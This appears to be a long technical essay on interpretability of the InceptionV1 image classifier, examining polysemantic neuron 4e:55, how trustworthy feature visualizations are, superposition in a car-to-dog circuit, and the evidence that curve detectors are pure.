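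A more direct test would be to cover the headlights in photographs of cars and the eyes in photographs of cats and measure how much the activation falls, or to show the neuron pairs of round lights with no car around them. Olah and colleagues described the tests they had run on curve detectors as a general toolkit, but for 4e:55 the essay relies on the optimized images and the photographs.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, developed a test based on weights. It looks for the smallest part of a network that still produces a given neuron's activations. Each pair of connected channels has a kernel, a small grid of weights, and the method scores the kernel by

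S = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's output at a position and f is the activation of the neuron under study. A kernel scores highly if it is active and the neuron is sensitive to it. The program keeps the highest-scoring kernels, sets the others to zero and does no further training. For one neuron in the third layer of AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the originals over 2,000 photographs.

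Scoring the kernels on one group of images at a time gives a separate subcircuit for each group. Hamblin and colleagues did this for a neuron that responds to terriers and to metal objects, and showed how the subcircuits combine to make a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron detects a single shared property, the subcircuits for its different images should be largely the same. Different subcircuits would be good evidence that the neuron's responses to each group have separate causes, but not that the groups are unrelated, since a dog-head neuron with separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads should split in the same way.

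### How far can the optimized images be trusted?

The argument about 4e:55 depends on the assumption that an optimized image shows what the neuron responds to in ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) challenged this assumption with two kinds of tampered network, a check on an untampered one, and theorems.

The first kind of tampering was a "fooling circuit" in InceptionV1. Take an output neuron F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. Add a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during optimization. With a large constant k, three more neurons compute:

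B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Let k = 100, D = 2 and F = 7. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 7 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 2, C is 0 and A equals D. Neuron A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image for it produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues could also make the optimized images show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Their classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When they gave every neuron in the last layer a false visualization, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

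The second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimized images usually excite neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units to a different network, ResNet-50, and gave them biases so negative that they fired only at these extreme activations and never on photographs. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

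These experiments show only that a neuron's optimized images can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. The check on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant, since nobody has suggested that someone tampered with 4e:55. If an optimized image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues compared these activations by rank correlation and rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. They used ten classes with ten optimized images each, because they estimated that the full comparison would take about 1,800 years.

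Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as dissimilar to an optimized image of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Photographs share lighting, backgrounds and other ordinary statistics that optimized images lack, so an optimized cat might score near 0 even if it shares some specifically cat-like activations with a photograph. The paper partly addresses this by repeating the check with two collections of photographs unlike those in ImageNet, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class within these collections still resembled each other much more than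 optimized images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. But optimized images may be much further from ordinary input than these photographs are, as the paper acknowledges. The check also covered only output neurons, whose correct meaning is known, and not neurons inside the network such as 4e:55.

The theorems ask what a person can infer about a function f from its highest and lowest points. Suppose the person knows the inputs that produce the maximum and the minimum, and the values f_max and f_min there. A person who always guesses the midpoint between these values is never wrong by more than

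(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any function, there is another with the same extremes on which the method does at least this badly. In one of their constructions, f₁ stays at 0 from x = 0 to x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, while f₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half and then stays at 1. Both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1.

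This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often training produces such misleading functions. The paper leaves that question open. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues (2021), people who had seen a neuron's optimized images did better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly activated it. This is compatible with the theorem, because a method with no guarantee may still work on many real neurons.

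This criticism does little to weaken the observation that both cats and cars excite 4e:55, because photographs in the dataset support it. Strongly activating photographs pass the similarity check automatically, since the network processes them as it does other photographs. The criticism applies more to the claim that cats and cars have no relevant property in common. A photograph of a car contains headlights, chrome, corners and road all at once, so it cannot show which of them excites the neuron. The optimized images were supposed to isolate the cause, and Geirhos and colleagues question this use of them. They recommend using feature visualization to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

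The theorem also applies to photographs, because a handful of top examples does not determine how the neuron responds to other images. Neither kind of evidence can therefore rule out that the neuron also responds to something else, or that its responses follow a different pattern at moderate activations. 4e:55 is still most likely polysemantic, since no one has proposed a shared property that fits cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. But the published evidence is too weak to support the essay's unqualified claim that the neuron is not responding to something they have in common.

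### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Polysemantic neurons matter for the Circuits project because they make weights hard to interpret. In the dog-head circuit, a negative weight from a left-facing detector to a right-facing one has an obvious meaning. But suppose 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, has a weight of 0.5 to a later neuron that responds to kittens and lorries. The weight might be there because cats are evidence for kittens, or because cars are evidence for lorries. It also means that cats count as evidence for lorries and cars as evidence for kittens, which is presumably unhelpful. All four connections share one weight, so we can't distinguish them by looking at its value.

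If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections, which a researcher cannot consider individually. The number grows with the length of the circuit, so a path through three such neurons has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible readings. In a convolution, the grid of weights between two neurons does not help separate these connections, because all 25 share it.

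The network can still separate the meanings by using other neurons. If a second neuron responds only to cars, a later neuron can compute ReLU((cat + car) − car) and recover the cat signal. A researcher can therefore interpret the connection from 4e:55 only together with the connection from the second neuron, and has to work out which neurons belong together before interpreting any of their weights. Olah and colleagues thought that one could still describe each case to which a polysemantic neuron responds, and reason about its circuits to some extent, but they called such neurons a major challenge for the project.

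### Two proposed remedies

In a single sentence, the essay suggests two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons, but it gives no procedure for either. One is to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which pure features replace the polysemantic neurons. The other is to train networks that do not develop such neurons.

In the simplest unfolding, a neuron that computes ReLU(cat + car) becomes two neurons, one for each term. If both new neurons keep the old outgoing weights, the rest of the network receives the same total as before. But this only makes the entangled connections visible. Splitting two connected neurons with five meanings each turns the weight between them into 25 weights with the same value. To find out which of these weights are useful, one would also have to unfold the other neurons that help to tell the meanings apart. Splitting a neuron also requires knowing its terms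 in advance, and a list of cats, foxes, legs and car fronts compiled by eye may be incomplete.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) carries out a version of this idea. It identifies polysemantic channels and splits each one into several channels that respond to one concept each. The new channels are part of the network itself, whereas a concurrent method separates the concepts only "virtually". Researchers can therefore optimize an image for each new channel without the mixture of subjects that made 4e:55 hard to interpret.

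Training a network without polysemantic neurons would avoid the need to separate their features later. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a network with only pure neurons would have to use more neurons or represent fewer features.

The essay says that both remedies amount to "disentangling representations", a problem other researchers were already studying. That work mostly concerned generative models, which produce images from a short list of internal numbers, and focused on features the researchers already knew about. An image classifier has no such list to check against. Olah and colleagues had found some features, such as boundaries between fine and coarse texture, that they had not expected.

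Much of the later work leaves the network unchanged but looks for different things in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports a shift from individual neurons to features, which it defines as geometric structures in activation space. According to the review, strengthening or suppressing a feature said to represent a concept should change the behaviour associated with that concept. None of the Distill discussions of 4e:55 reports such an experiment.

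## March 2020: a car detector spread over dog neurons, and the idea of superposition

Olah and colleagues used a car detector in layer mixed4c, rather than the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55, to explain why polysemantic neurons form. They followed the car signal forward one layer and found it in neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this spreading of a feature "superposition" and argued that it lets a network use fewer neurons.

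### A car detector and the layer after it

The car detector, neuron 4c:447, combines a window detector with a wheel detector. Olah and colleagues also show a third input from layer mixed4b, neuron 4b:491. This is presumably the car-body detector, because Olah described the car detector as a combination of windows, wheels and car bodies in his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

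Windows excite the neuron at the top of its grid of weights, and wheels excite it at the bottom. The size of the grid can be worked out from the neuron's number, 4c:447, if the channels keep the order in which Szegedy and colleagues list each layer's branches. Mixed4c's neurons would then be numbered 0 to 127 for the 1 × 1 branch, 128 to 383 for the 3 × 3 branch, 384 to 447 for the 5 × 5 branch and 448 to 511 for the pooling branch. This would make 4c:447 the last neuron of the 5 × 5 branch. Its weights would cover five of the 14 grid positions in each direction, over a third of the photograph's height, which leaves room for windows above and wheels below.

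*Visualizing Weights* shows the same arrangement for a car neuron in another way. At each position in its grid, the neuron has one weight for every channel of the layer below. These weights form a direction in that layer's activation space, so one can optimize an image for that direction. The resulting images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones.

Olah and colleagues report that the next layer, mixed4d, spreads the car signal over several neurons that appear to mainly detect other things, notably dogs, rather than passing it to a more refined car neuron. Their diagram links 4c:447 to three of these neurons: 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417. They do not give the weights' sizes or report how strongly photographs of cars activate the three neurons.

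### Why they called the mixture deliberate

From this circuit, Olah and colleagues infer that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Their argument has five steps:

1. Layer mixed4c has a pure car neuron.
2. Layer mixed4d has no pure car neuron and carries the car feature on dog neurons.
3. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture does not come from a failure to tell them apart.
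4. Mixing frees neurons for more important features, and later layers can still recover what they need as long as cars and dogs do not co-occur.
5. Polysemantic neurons are therefore deliberate, in some sense.

Training has no intentions, so "deliberate" presumably means that the mixture helps the network classify images and that training favoured it for that reason.

The evidence that 4c:447 is pure consists of an optimized image and the neuron's weights from three sensible inputs. The researchers had seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, but they report no comparable set of tests for the car neuron. The images in *Visualizing Weights* cannot settle whether it is pure, because the method fails when one position responds to several very different things. In the 2023 talk, Olah compared optimized images to variable names in a program. They suggest what a neuron does and provide some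 evidence, but they are not decisive. The argument only needs a neuron that responds to cars and not to dogs, though, so it would still hold if 4c:447 also responded to boats, for example.

The essay claims that none of the 528 neurons in mixed4d is a pure car neuron, but it does not describe how the researchers searched them. They may have looked only at the neurons with the largest weights from 4c:447, which would miss a car neuron that mixed4d builds afresh from window and wheel detectors in mixed4c. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for the CVPR computer vision conference later in 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The share was about 80% in the early layers, so it must have been much lower in the later ones.

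A positive weight from the car detector 4c:447 to a dog neuron does not guarantee that cars excite the dog neuron. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the dog neuron also has a weight of −0.5 from a wheel detector in mixed4c. A car that makes both detectors fire at 2 then contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the dog neuron's input. Measuring the dog neurons' activations on photographs of cars would show whether cars excite them.

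Olah and colleagues write that one could imagine polysemantic neurons being hard to avoid because detecting cars and detecting dogs were so intertwined in the network. If 4c:447 responds to cars but not dogs, that explanation is ruled out, because the network had already separated the two before mixing them.

However, the bottlenecks between the two layers could force the car and dog signals together again. By the same numbering as before, 4d:241 and 4d:277 belong to the 3 × 3 branch of mixed4d and 4d:417 to the 5 × 5 branch. These branches receive the 512 channels of mixed4c through bottlenecks of 144 and 32 channels, respectively. The car signal has to share these few channels with other signals, and *Visualizing Weights* notes that bottleneck layers are often polysemantic. A neuron that gathers evidence for dogs from 32 shared channels might unavoidably pick up some evidence for cars.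 Szegedy and colleagues expected this kind of problem when they designed the network, and they wanted to compress signals only where necessary because compressed information is "harder to model".

Mixed4d could have kept a pure car detector despite its bottlenecks, because it also has a 1 × 1 branch of 112 neurons that receive all 512 channels directly. A neuron there with a weight of 1 from 4c:447 and 0 from every other channel would copy the car detector exactly. If the essay is right about mixed4d, training produced no such neuron. This supports the claim that the mixture was avoidable but does not show that it was useful, since training might have left it in place by chance.

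### Interference in a layer of four neurons

Mixing features can save neurons only if later layers can still tell the features apart. The following example shows when they can. Its numbers are invented and do not come from InceptionV1.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each of which detects one kind of dog. The dogs' directions are the axes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Cars have no neuron of their own. A car makes all four neurons fire at half strength, so its direction is (½, ½, ½, ½), which also has length 1. A neuron in the next layer detects cars by taking the dot product with this direction, subtracting 0.6 and applying ReLU:

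car = ReLU(½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃ + ½a₄ − 0.6)

| In the image | Activations | Dot product | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.4 |
| One dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two different dogs | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| A car and one dog | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A single dog gives a dot product of 0.5 even though there is no car. This false response is interference, caused by the overlap between the two directions. The bias of −0.6 and the ReLU remove it. Two different dogs produce twice as much interference, which passes the threshold, so the next layer detects a car that is not there.

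The dog features need the same protection. A car makes the first dog neuron fire at 0.5, so a later neuron that detects this dog also has to subtract 0.6. It then outputs 0.4 for the dog and 0 for the car.

Using a threshold can cause errors when activations vary in strength. A faint car at half strength gives a dot product of 0.5, which is too low to be detected. A single dog that activates its neuron at 2 instead of 1 gives a dot product of 1 and is falsely detected as a car. The method therefore works best for features that are either clearly present or clearly absent.

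Different readout weights would not solve the problem of the two dogs. With any weights w₁ to w₄, a car scores half their total. The average score of the six possible pairs of dogs is also half the total, because each weight occurs in three of the pairs. At least one pair therefore scores at least as high as a car, and any threshold low enough to accept the car also accepts that pair. A more complicated readout could distinguish (1, 1, 0, 0) from the car, but no readout could distinguish a car from four dogs at half strength, because their activations are the same.

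Elhage and colleagues say interference stays tolerable because sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, rarely fire together, and because a non-linear function such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. To see the effect of sparsity in the four-neuron example, suppose the car and each of the four dogs appear independently in 10% of images. Two or more dogs then appear in 5.2% of images, and about a third of the readout's car detections are false. If each appears in only 1% of images, two or more dogs appear in 0.06%, and about one detection in 18 is false.

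Olah and colleagues instead write that the network can accurately retrieve the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not co-occur. In the example, a car with one dog is harmless, since both readouts fire, although too strongly. The car readout fails when several dogs appear together. The condition also needs to cover the car feature, which is the one without its own neuron.

This matters for the real circuit because dog neurons probably often fire together. A single photograph of a dog contains a snout, ears and fur, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for these. If one dog activated 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417 at once, the combined activation could resemble the one a car produces. To tell the dog from a car, a later neuron would need inhibition from other dog neurons that cars do not excite. Spreading the car feature over neurons that respond to different dogs would work better. Measuring how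 often the three neurons fire at the same position would help test whether the circuit does this, but the essay gives no such figures.

Interference also depends on position. A dog and a car at opposite ends of a photograph need not interfere, because they activate the neurons at different points of the grid. A dog leaning out of a car window is harder to distinguish from the car, because the two activate the neurons at nearby points.

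### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit?

Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their dot product is zero, so neither interferes with the other. A layer of n neurons has at most n mutually orthogonal directions. In a footnote, Olah and colleagues attribute superposition to the fact that the number of *almost* orthogonal directions can be exponentially large. They don't derive this, but a short derivation starts from random directions.

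The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and it measures how much they interfere with each other. Let ε be the largest absolute value of this cosine that the network can tolerate.

1. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average cosine of 0, and its typical size is 1/√n. For the 528 neurons of mixed4d, this is about 0.044.
2. Large cosines are rare. The probability that the cosine of two random directions is larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
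3. N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than N²/2. The expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is therefore less than N²e^(−nε²/2).
4. If N = e^(nε²/4), this expected number is below 1. Some choices of N directions must then have no such pair at all.

So about e^(nε²/4) directions fit with all cosines below ε. For the width of mixed4d, the formula gives:

| Largest cosine ε | nε²/4 | Directions guaranteed |
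|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | about 4 |
| 0.2 | 5.28 | about 196 |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | about 3,800 |
| 0.3 | 11.88 | about 144,000 |

At ε = 0.2, the formula guarantees fewer directions than the 528 axes, which do not interfere. It guarantees more than 528 only above about ε = 0.22. How much a network could gain from superposition therefore depends heavily on how much interference it can tolerate. The guaranteed number of directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. At ε = 0.3, every 100 extra neurons multiply it by about 9.5 but add only 100 axes.

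These figures are guarantees, and carefully chosen directions do better than random ones. In 528 dimensions, the counterpart of the car direction from the four-neuron example has every entry equal to 1/√528. Its cosine with each axis is only 0.044, so 23 axis features would have to fire together to imitate a car, compared with two in the four-neuron example. If entries can also be −1/√528, there are 528 such directions that are mutually orthogonal. Adding the axes gives 1,056 directions, with no cosine above 0.044 between any two.

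InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative. Two random directions with only positive entries have a cosine of about 0.64, which is far from orthogonal. To keep its features nearly orthogonal, a layer would have to use only a few neurons for each feature, unless the features raise and lower activations around a baseline.

A code that uses few neurons per feature can still represent many features. Suppose each feature makes three of the 528 neurons fire equally, as in the diagram of the car circuit, and no two features share more than one neuron. The cosine similarity between any two features is then at most 1/3. The 528 neurons form 139,128 pairs, and each feature uses three pairs, so there is room for about 46,000 features. But if three other features each share a different neuron with the car feature, they could together make all three of its neurons fire when no car is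 present.

The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a network can use at once, as Olah pointed out in the 2023 note on distributed representations. Features that combine freely need about one neuron each. Exponentially many can fit if they never combine, or if no more than a fixed number are active at once. Recovering features from such a code takes a non-linear step.

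Elhage and colleagues give a more precise limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover n features from m neurons when at most k features are active at once, m has to be at least proportional to k log(n/k). If each feature is active in a fixed share p of inputs, k grows with n, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ c · n · p · log(1/p)

for some constant c. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. It can be a large multiple of it, and the multiple depends on sparsity. Reducing p from 10% to 1% raises the limit on the number of features fivefold.

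### Did mixed4d have more features than neurons?

The geometry shows that a layer could hold more features than neurons, but it doesn't show that mixed4d does. A feature can also be spread over several neurons when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of orthogonal features that don't line up with the neurons, and Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can help represent every feature without any superposition.

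Features can overlap even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with a dog producing the activations (1, 0) and a car producing (1, 1). The first neuron is polysemantic, and the two directions are far from orthogonal. But the second neuron gives the amount of car, and the first minus the second gives the amount of dog. Both readouts are exact, even when a dog and a car appear together.

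Elhage and colleagues have a formal test that separates the cases. Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The entries of WᵀW are then the dot products between features, and the code is in superposition if this matrix has no inverse. For the dog and the car with two neurons, it is

WᵀW = [1 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, so it has an inverse and there is no superposition. In the earlier example, five directions share four neurons. WᵀW has five rows and columns, but the directions span only four dimensions, so it has no inverse.

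Applying the test to mixed4d would require a list of its features, which Olah and colleagues did not have. The layer has 528 neurons and the one before it has 512, so the network did not have to drop the car neuron to fit a smaller layer. It may have used the neurons for new features, which is plausible in a network with about a hundred categories of dog, but the essay does not estimate how many features the layer would have to hold.

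The essay also does not trace the car feature into later layers. If the network stores the feature on dog neurons for later use, some neuron in mixed4e should combine those neurons' activations in a way that separates cars from dogs. An obvious candidate is 4e:55, which responds to the fronts of cars and receives its input from mixed4d. Olah and colleagues do not connect the two examples, so 4e:55 might get its car signal from other neurons.

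The researchers could also have tested the circuit by setting the weights from 4c:447 to the three dog neurons to zero and measuring whether the network got worse at recognizing cars. If it did not, the car signal on these neurons might be a side effect with no function. If it did, they could have checked whether the network also got better at recognizing dogs, as it should if the car signal interferes with recognizing dogs. Olah's CVPR slides report an experiment of this type for the dog-head circuit, in which removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides report no such experiment for the car circuit.

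The essay's case for superposition in InceptionV1 rests on one well-chosen circuit and a plausible interpretation of it. The circuit shows at most that a feature with its own neuron in one layer can lack one in the next. Estimating how common this is in the network requires other evidence. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still said only that superposition "seems to be prevalent" in layers mixed4a to mixed4e.

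### From weight studies to a named phenomenon

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights, and the car circuit came out of that work. Before moving from Google Brain to OpenAI, he gave a seminar at MIT, and its announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Interpretability and Safety*, already includes the question of how networks implement the detectors that researchers find in them. Goh then discovered the first pattern that recurred across circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized.

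Olah presented the ideas behind the essay on October 21, 2019, in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI in Vancouver. The programme of the host conference, IEEE VIS (2019), lists the talk as "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks". The abstract compares visualizations of networks to the microscope and describes "a rich world of interacting features", but does not mention superposition or polysemantic neurons. Olah also gave informal versions of the talk at several research institutes. The essay's historical note does not specify which of its ideas these talks included, so the most reliable date for the car argument's first public appearance is March 2020, when the essay was published.

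In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that others had made similar claims about features and universality, but they name no predecessors for superposition. The part about the car circuit cites no earlier work, and the footnote on geometry has no reference. Elhage and colleagues, who include Olah, later described earlier work on the idea by Arora and co-workers and by Goh, none of which *Zoom In* cites. Arora and co-workers had suggested that the vector a language model uses for a word with several meanings may be a superposition of one vector for each meaning. They extended this to many sparse "atoms of discourse", and Goh explored the idea for other kinds of vectors.

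Elhage and colleagues describe the work on polysemantic neurons as a parallel development. It began with the idea that a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous on its own, but the activations of other neurons resolve the ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues also mention a related idea from Cheung and co-workers, who studied whether one set of weights can store several complete models.

*Zoom In* describes superposition in two slightly different ways. Its discussion of polysemantic neurons describes a circuit that spreads a feature across many neurons, "presumably" to fit more features into a limited number of them. Its passage on cars uses the term for the spreading of the car feature over dog neurons, and offers saving neurons as a separate explanation. Under the second description, a researcher can observe superposition in the weights without knowing how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues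 instead define superposition as having more features than dimensions, so the shortage of dimensions is part of the definition. The glossary in *Zoom In* has entries for "pure", "polysemantic" and "circuit motif", but none for superposition.

Olah and colleagues call superposition a "phenomenon" and list it as a circuit motif, a term they borrowed from systems biology for an abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits. Their other motifs are equivariance, in which weights rotate along with the orientation of the feature, and the union over left-facing and right-facing dog heads. They report seeing such patterns throughout InceptionV1 and in other models, but the car is the only case of superposition they work out, so they assert that it recurs without documenting it. They discuss superposition under their claim that people can rigorously study and understand circuits, one of the three claims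 they label speculative.

The later name "superposition hypothesis" fits the evidence better. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in a neural network, and they built small artificial models to demonstrate it. In a 2023 talk, Olah introduced superposition as "one hypothesis" for why polysemantic neurons exist.

The CVPR slides are more tentative than the essay. They list as open questions how widespread polysemantic neurons are, why they form, and whether they can be detected without a person inspecting each neuron. Another open question is whether networks contain "hidden features" that nobody notices because each is always a small part of many neurons. The car feature was easy to follow into mixed4d because it had its own neuron in mixed4c. A feature that never has its own neuron would provide no such starting point.

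## April 2020 to February 2021: pure neurons, mixed neurons and small weights in InceptionV1

The car circuit was one hand-picked example. Over the following year, the Circuits thread examined InceptionV1 more systematically, mainly its first five layers. Its articles gave good evidence that a neuron can have one main meaning. They also raised doubts about how much one can learn from strong activations and large weights alone.

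### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

In April 2020 the thread's second article sorted every neuron from conv2d0 to mixed3b into families. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on each neuron in the network. The researchers judged a neuron by the images optimized to excite it, the photographs that excite it, the earlier neurons it takes input from and the later neurons that use it. They wrote separate articles about a few families but spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons.

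Most of the 64 neurons in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters, which detect an edge at a particular position and angle, or detectors of contrasting colours. *Dynamically Typed*, a machine learning newsletter, put the share at 85%. Some neurons in conv2d1 combine several Gabor filters, so that it no longer matters which side of the edge is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 detect lines. Mixed3a has detectors for small circles and triangles, and for the absence of colour. Fifteen neurons in the same layer respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and are the subject of *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the thread. By mixed3b there are boundary detectors, detectors for parted fur and crude detectors for small heads.

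The researchers called these families ad hoc. They suspected that some were "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. Researchers outside the group partially checked the families in the first two layers in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020). They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions in activation space whose values vary independently of each other. With 16 directions per layer, they recovered every property they had expected from the Gabor and colour families, such as an edge's frequency and angle and four pairs of contrasting colours. They made no predictions for the neurons that the taxonomy had left uncategorized, so the check doesn't cover those.

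Many neurons in mixed3b are hard to fit into the taxonomy. They have no simple description in terms of lines and colours but are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early stages of detectors for an animal's body part, but still respond to many other stimuli. The article treats them as unfinished detectors. They could equally be polysemantic, and the article has no evidence to show which they are.

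The stimulus that activates a neuron most may not show how the network uses it. The triangle detectors in mixed3a respond most strongly to triangles, but later neurons often seem to use them as detectors of several edges at once. Automatic labelling did not solve this problem. Network Dissection's concept-matching method paired neuron 3b:372 with cats, while the researchers thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

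The neurons that had suggested superposition are all in mixed4c to mixed4e, after the last layer the taxonomy covers. A year later, *Branch Specialization* (2021), also part of the thread, noted that the team still had no full taxonomy of mixed4a. The thread's best-documented neurons therefore come from a part of the network where polysemantic neurons had never been the main problem.

### Does a curve detector have a second meaning?

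The thread's third article was about the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. It claimed, among other things, that these neurons are pure, which means that they have no meaningful secondary function. Such an absence is hard to establish because no finite set of images can cover everything a neuron might respond to, so the researchers looked where a second meaning would be most likely to show up. For the experiments that needed manual work, they concentrated on unit 3b:379.

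They first optimized images to maximize the activation of curve detectors. Every attempt produced curves, even with the diversity term, which had revealed both cats and cars for 4e:55. The article presents this as strong evidence against polysemanticity in the usual sense, where a neuron responds about equally to different kinds of stimulus. But optimization searches for extreme activations, so if a neuron responded strongly to curves and weakly to something quite different, the second stimulus might never appear.

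They therefore sampled ordinary photographs at every level of activation. They measured activation as the neuron's input to the ReLU, which also shows how strongly an image inhibits the neuron. For 3b:379, this input averaged about −200, and the neuron fired in only 11% of cases.

| Input to the ReLU | What the sampled images tend to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the optimized images |
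| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc at all, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

This progression is sensible, and no new subject takes over at any level. But the photographs alone don't show what excites the neuron. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. To find the cause, the researchers multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight to 3b:379 and drew an image of the resulting combination. From such drawings, they concluded that the neuron fires because of the curves in the photographs.

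Next, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and strong responses were almost always to curves. He found the task surprisingly hard. After hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there.

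Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the researchers also drew their own, varying the radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons responded more weakly to sharp angles, and mostly when one of the angle's two lines ran along the neuron's preferred curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner, which is evidence against the neurons responding to any shape with the right orientation.

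To measure tuning curves, the researchers rotated the stimulus and recorded each neuron's activation at every angle. Each curve had a single bump around the neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the neuron tuned to the next orientation started. There were some gaps between these neurons' preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) filled several of them with directions that combine neurons.

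The same test gave less tidy results in nearby layers. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers called echoes. The echoes disappear by mixed3b. In mixed4a, neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded to curves at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A tilted circle contains curves at several orientations, so this one description would account for all three responses. The example is a reason to be a little more cautious about treating cats and cars as separate meanings of 4e:55, though no one has found a comparable description for that neuron.

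### What the weak responses leave open

When 3b:379 fires, it usually fires weakly, and most of the images that excite it weakly had not been labelled as curves. Its strong, selective responses are too rare to be visible in a plot of frequency alone.

The researchers argued that a response should count in proportion to its size. If a neuron fires nine times at 100 and once at 900, the strong response contributes as much to its total output as the nine weak ones together. In general, an activation a that occurs with probability p(a) contributes a · p(a) to the expected activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers called the measure conservative because later layers that keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood give strong responses even more influence.

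A rough calculation shows how much room the other 45% leaves. The researchers found that the neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is μ, then the firings above a level t contribute this share of the total:

(1 + t/μ) · e^(−t/μ)

The share is 55% when t is about 1.5μ, and only about 22% of firings exceed that level. So if the images labelled as curves were the strongest ones, they would make up about 22% of firings, and images with no labelled curve the other 78%. The weakest half of all firings contributes only about 15% of the output, so the images with no labelled curve cannot all fall in that half, and some must excite the neuron at moderate strength.

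The researchers attributed these cases to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They visualized what had excited the neuron in images labelled as having no curve, and found subtle curves in many of them. This is reasonable evidence, but the method tends to show curves because it visualizes the mixed3a neurons that drove the response, and some of those are curve detectors too. The method is also approximate, because 3b:379 receives its input through a bottleneck whose ReLU it ignores.

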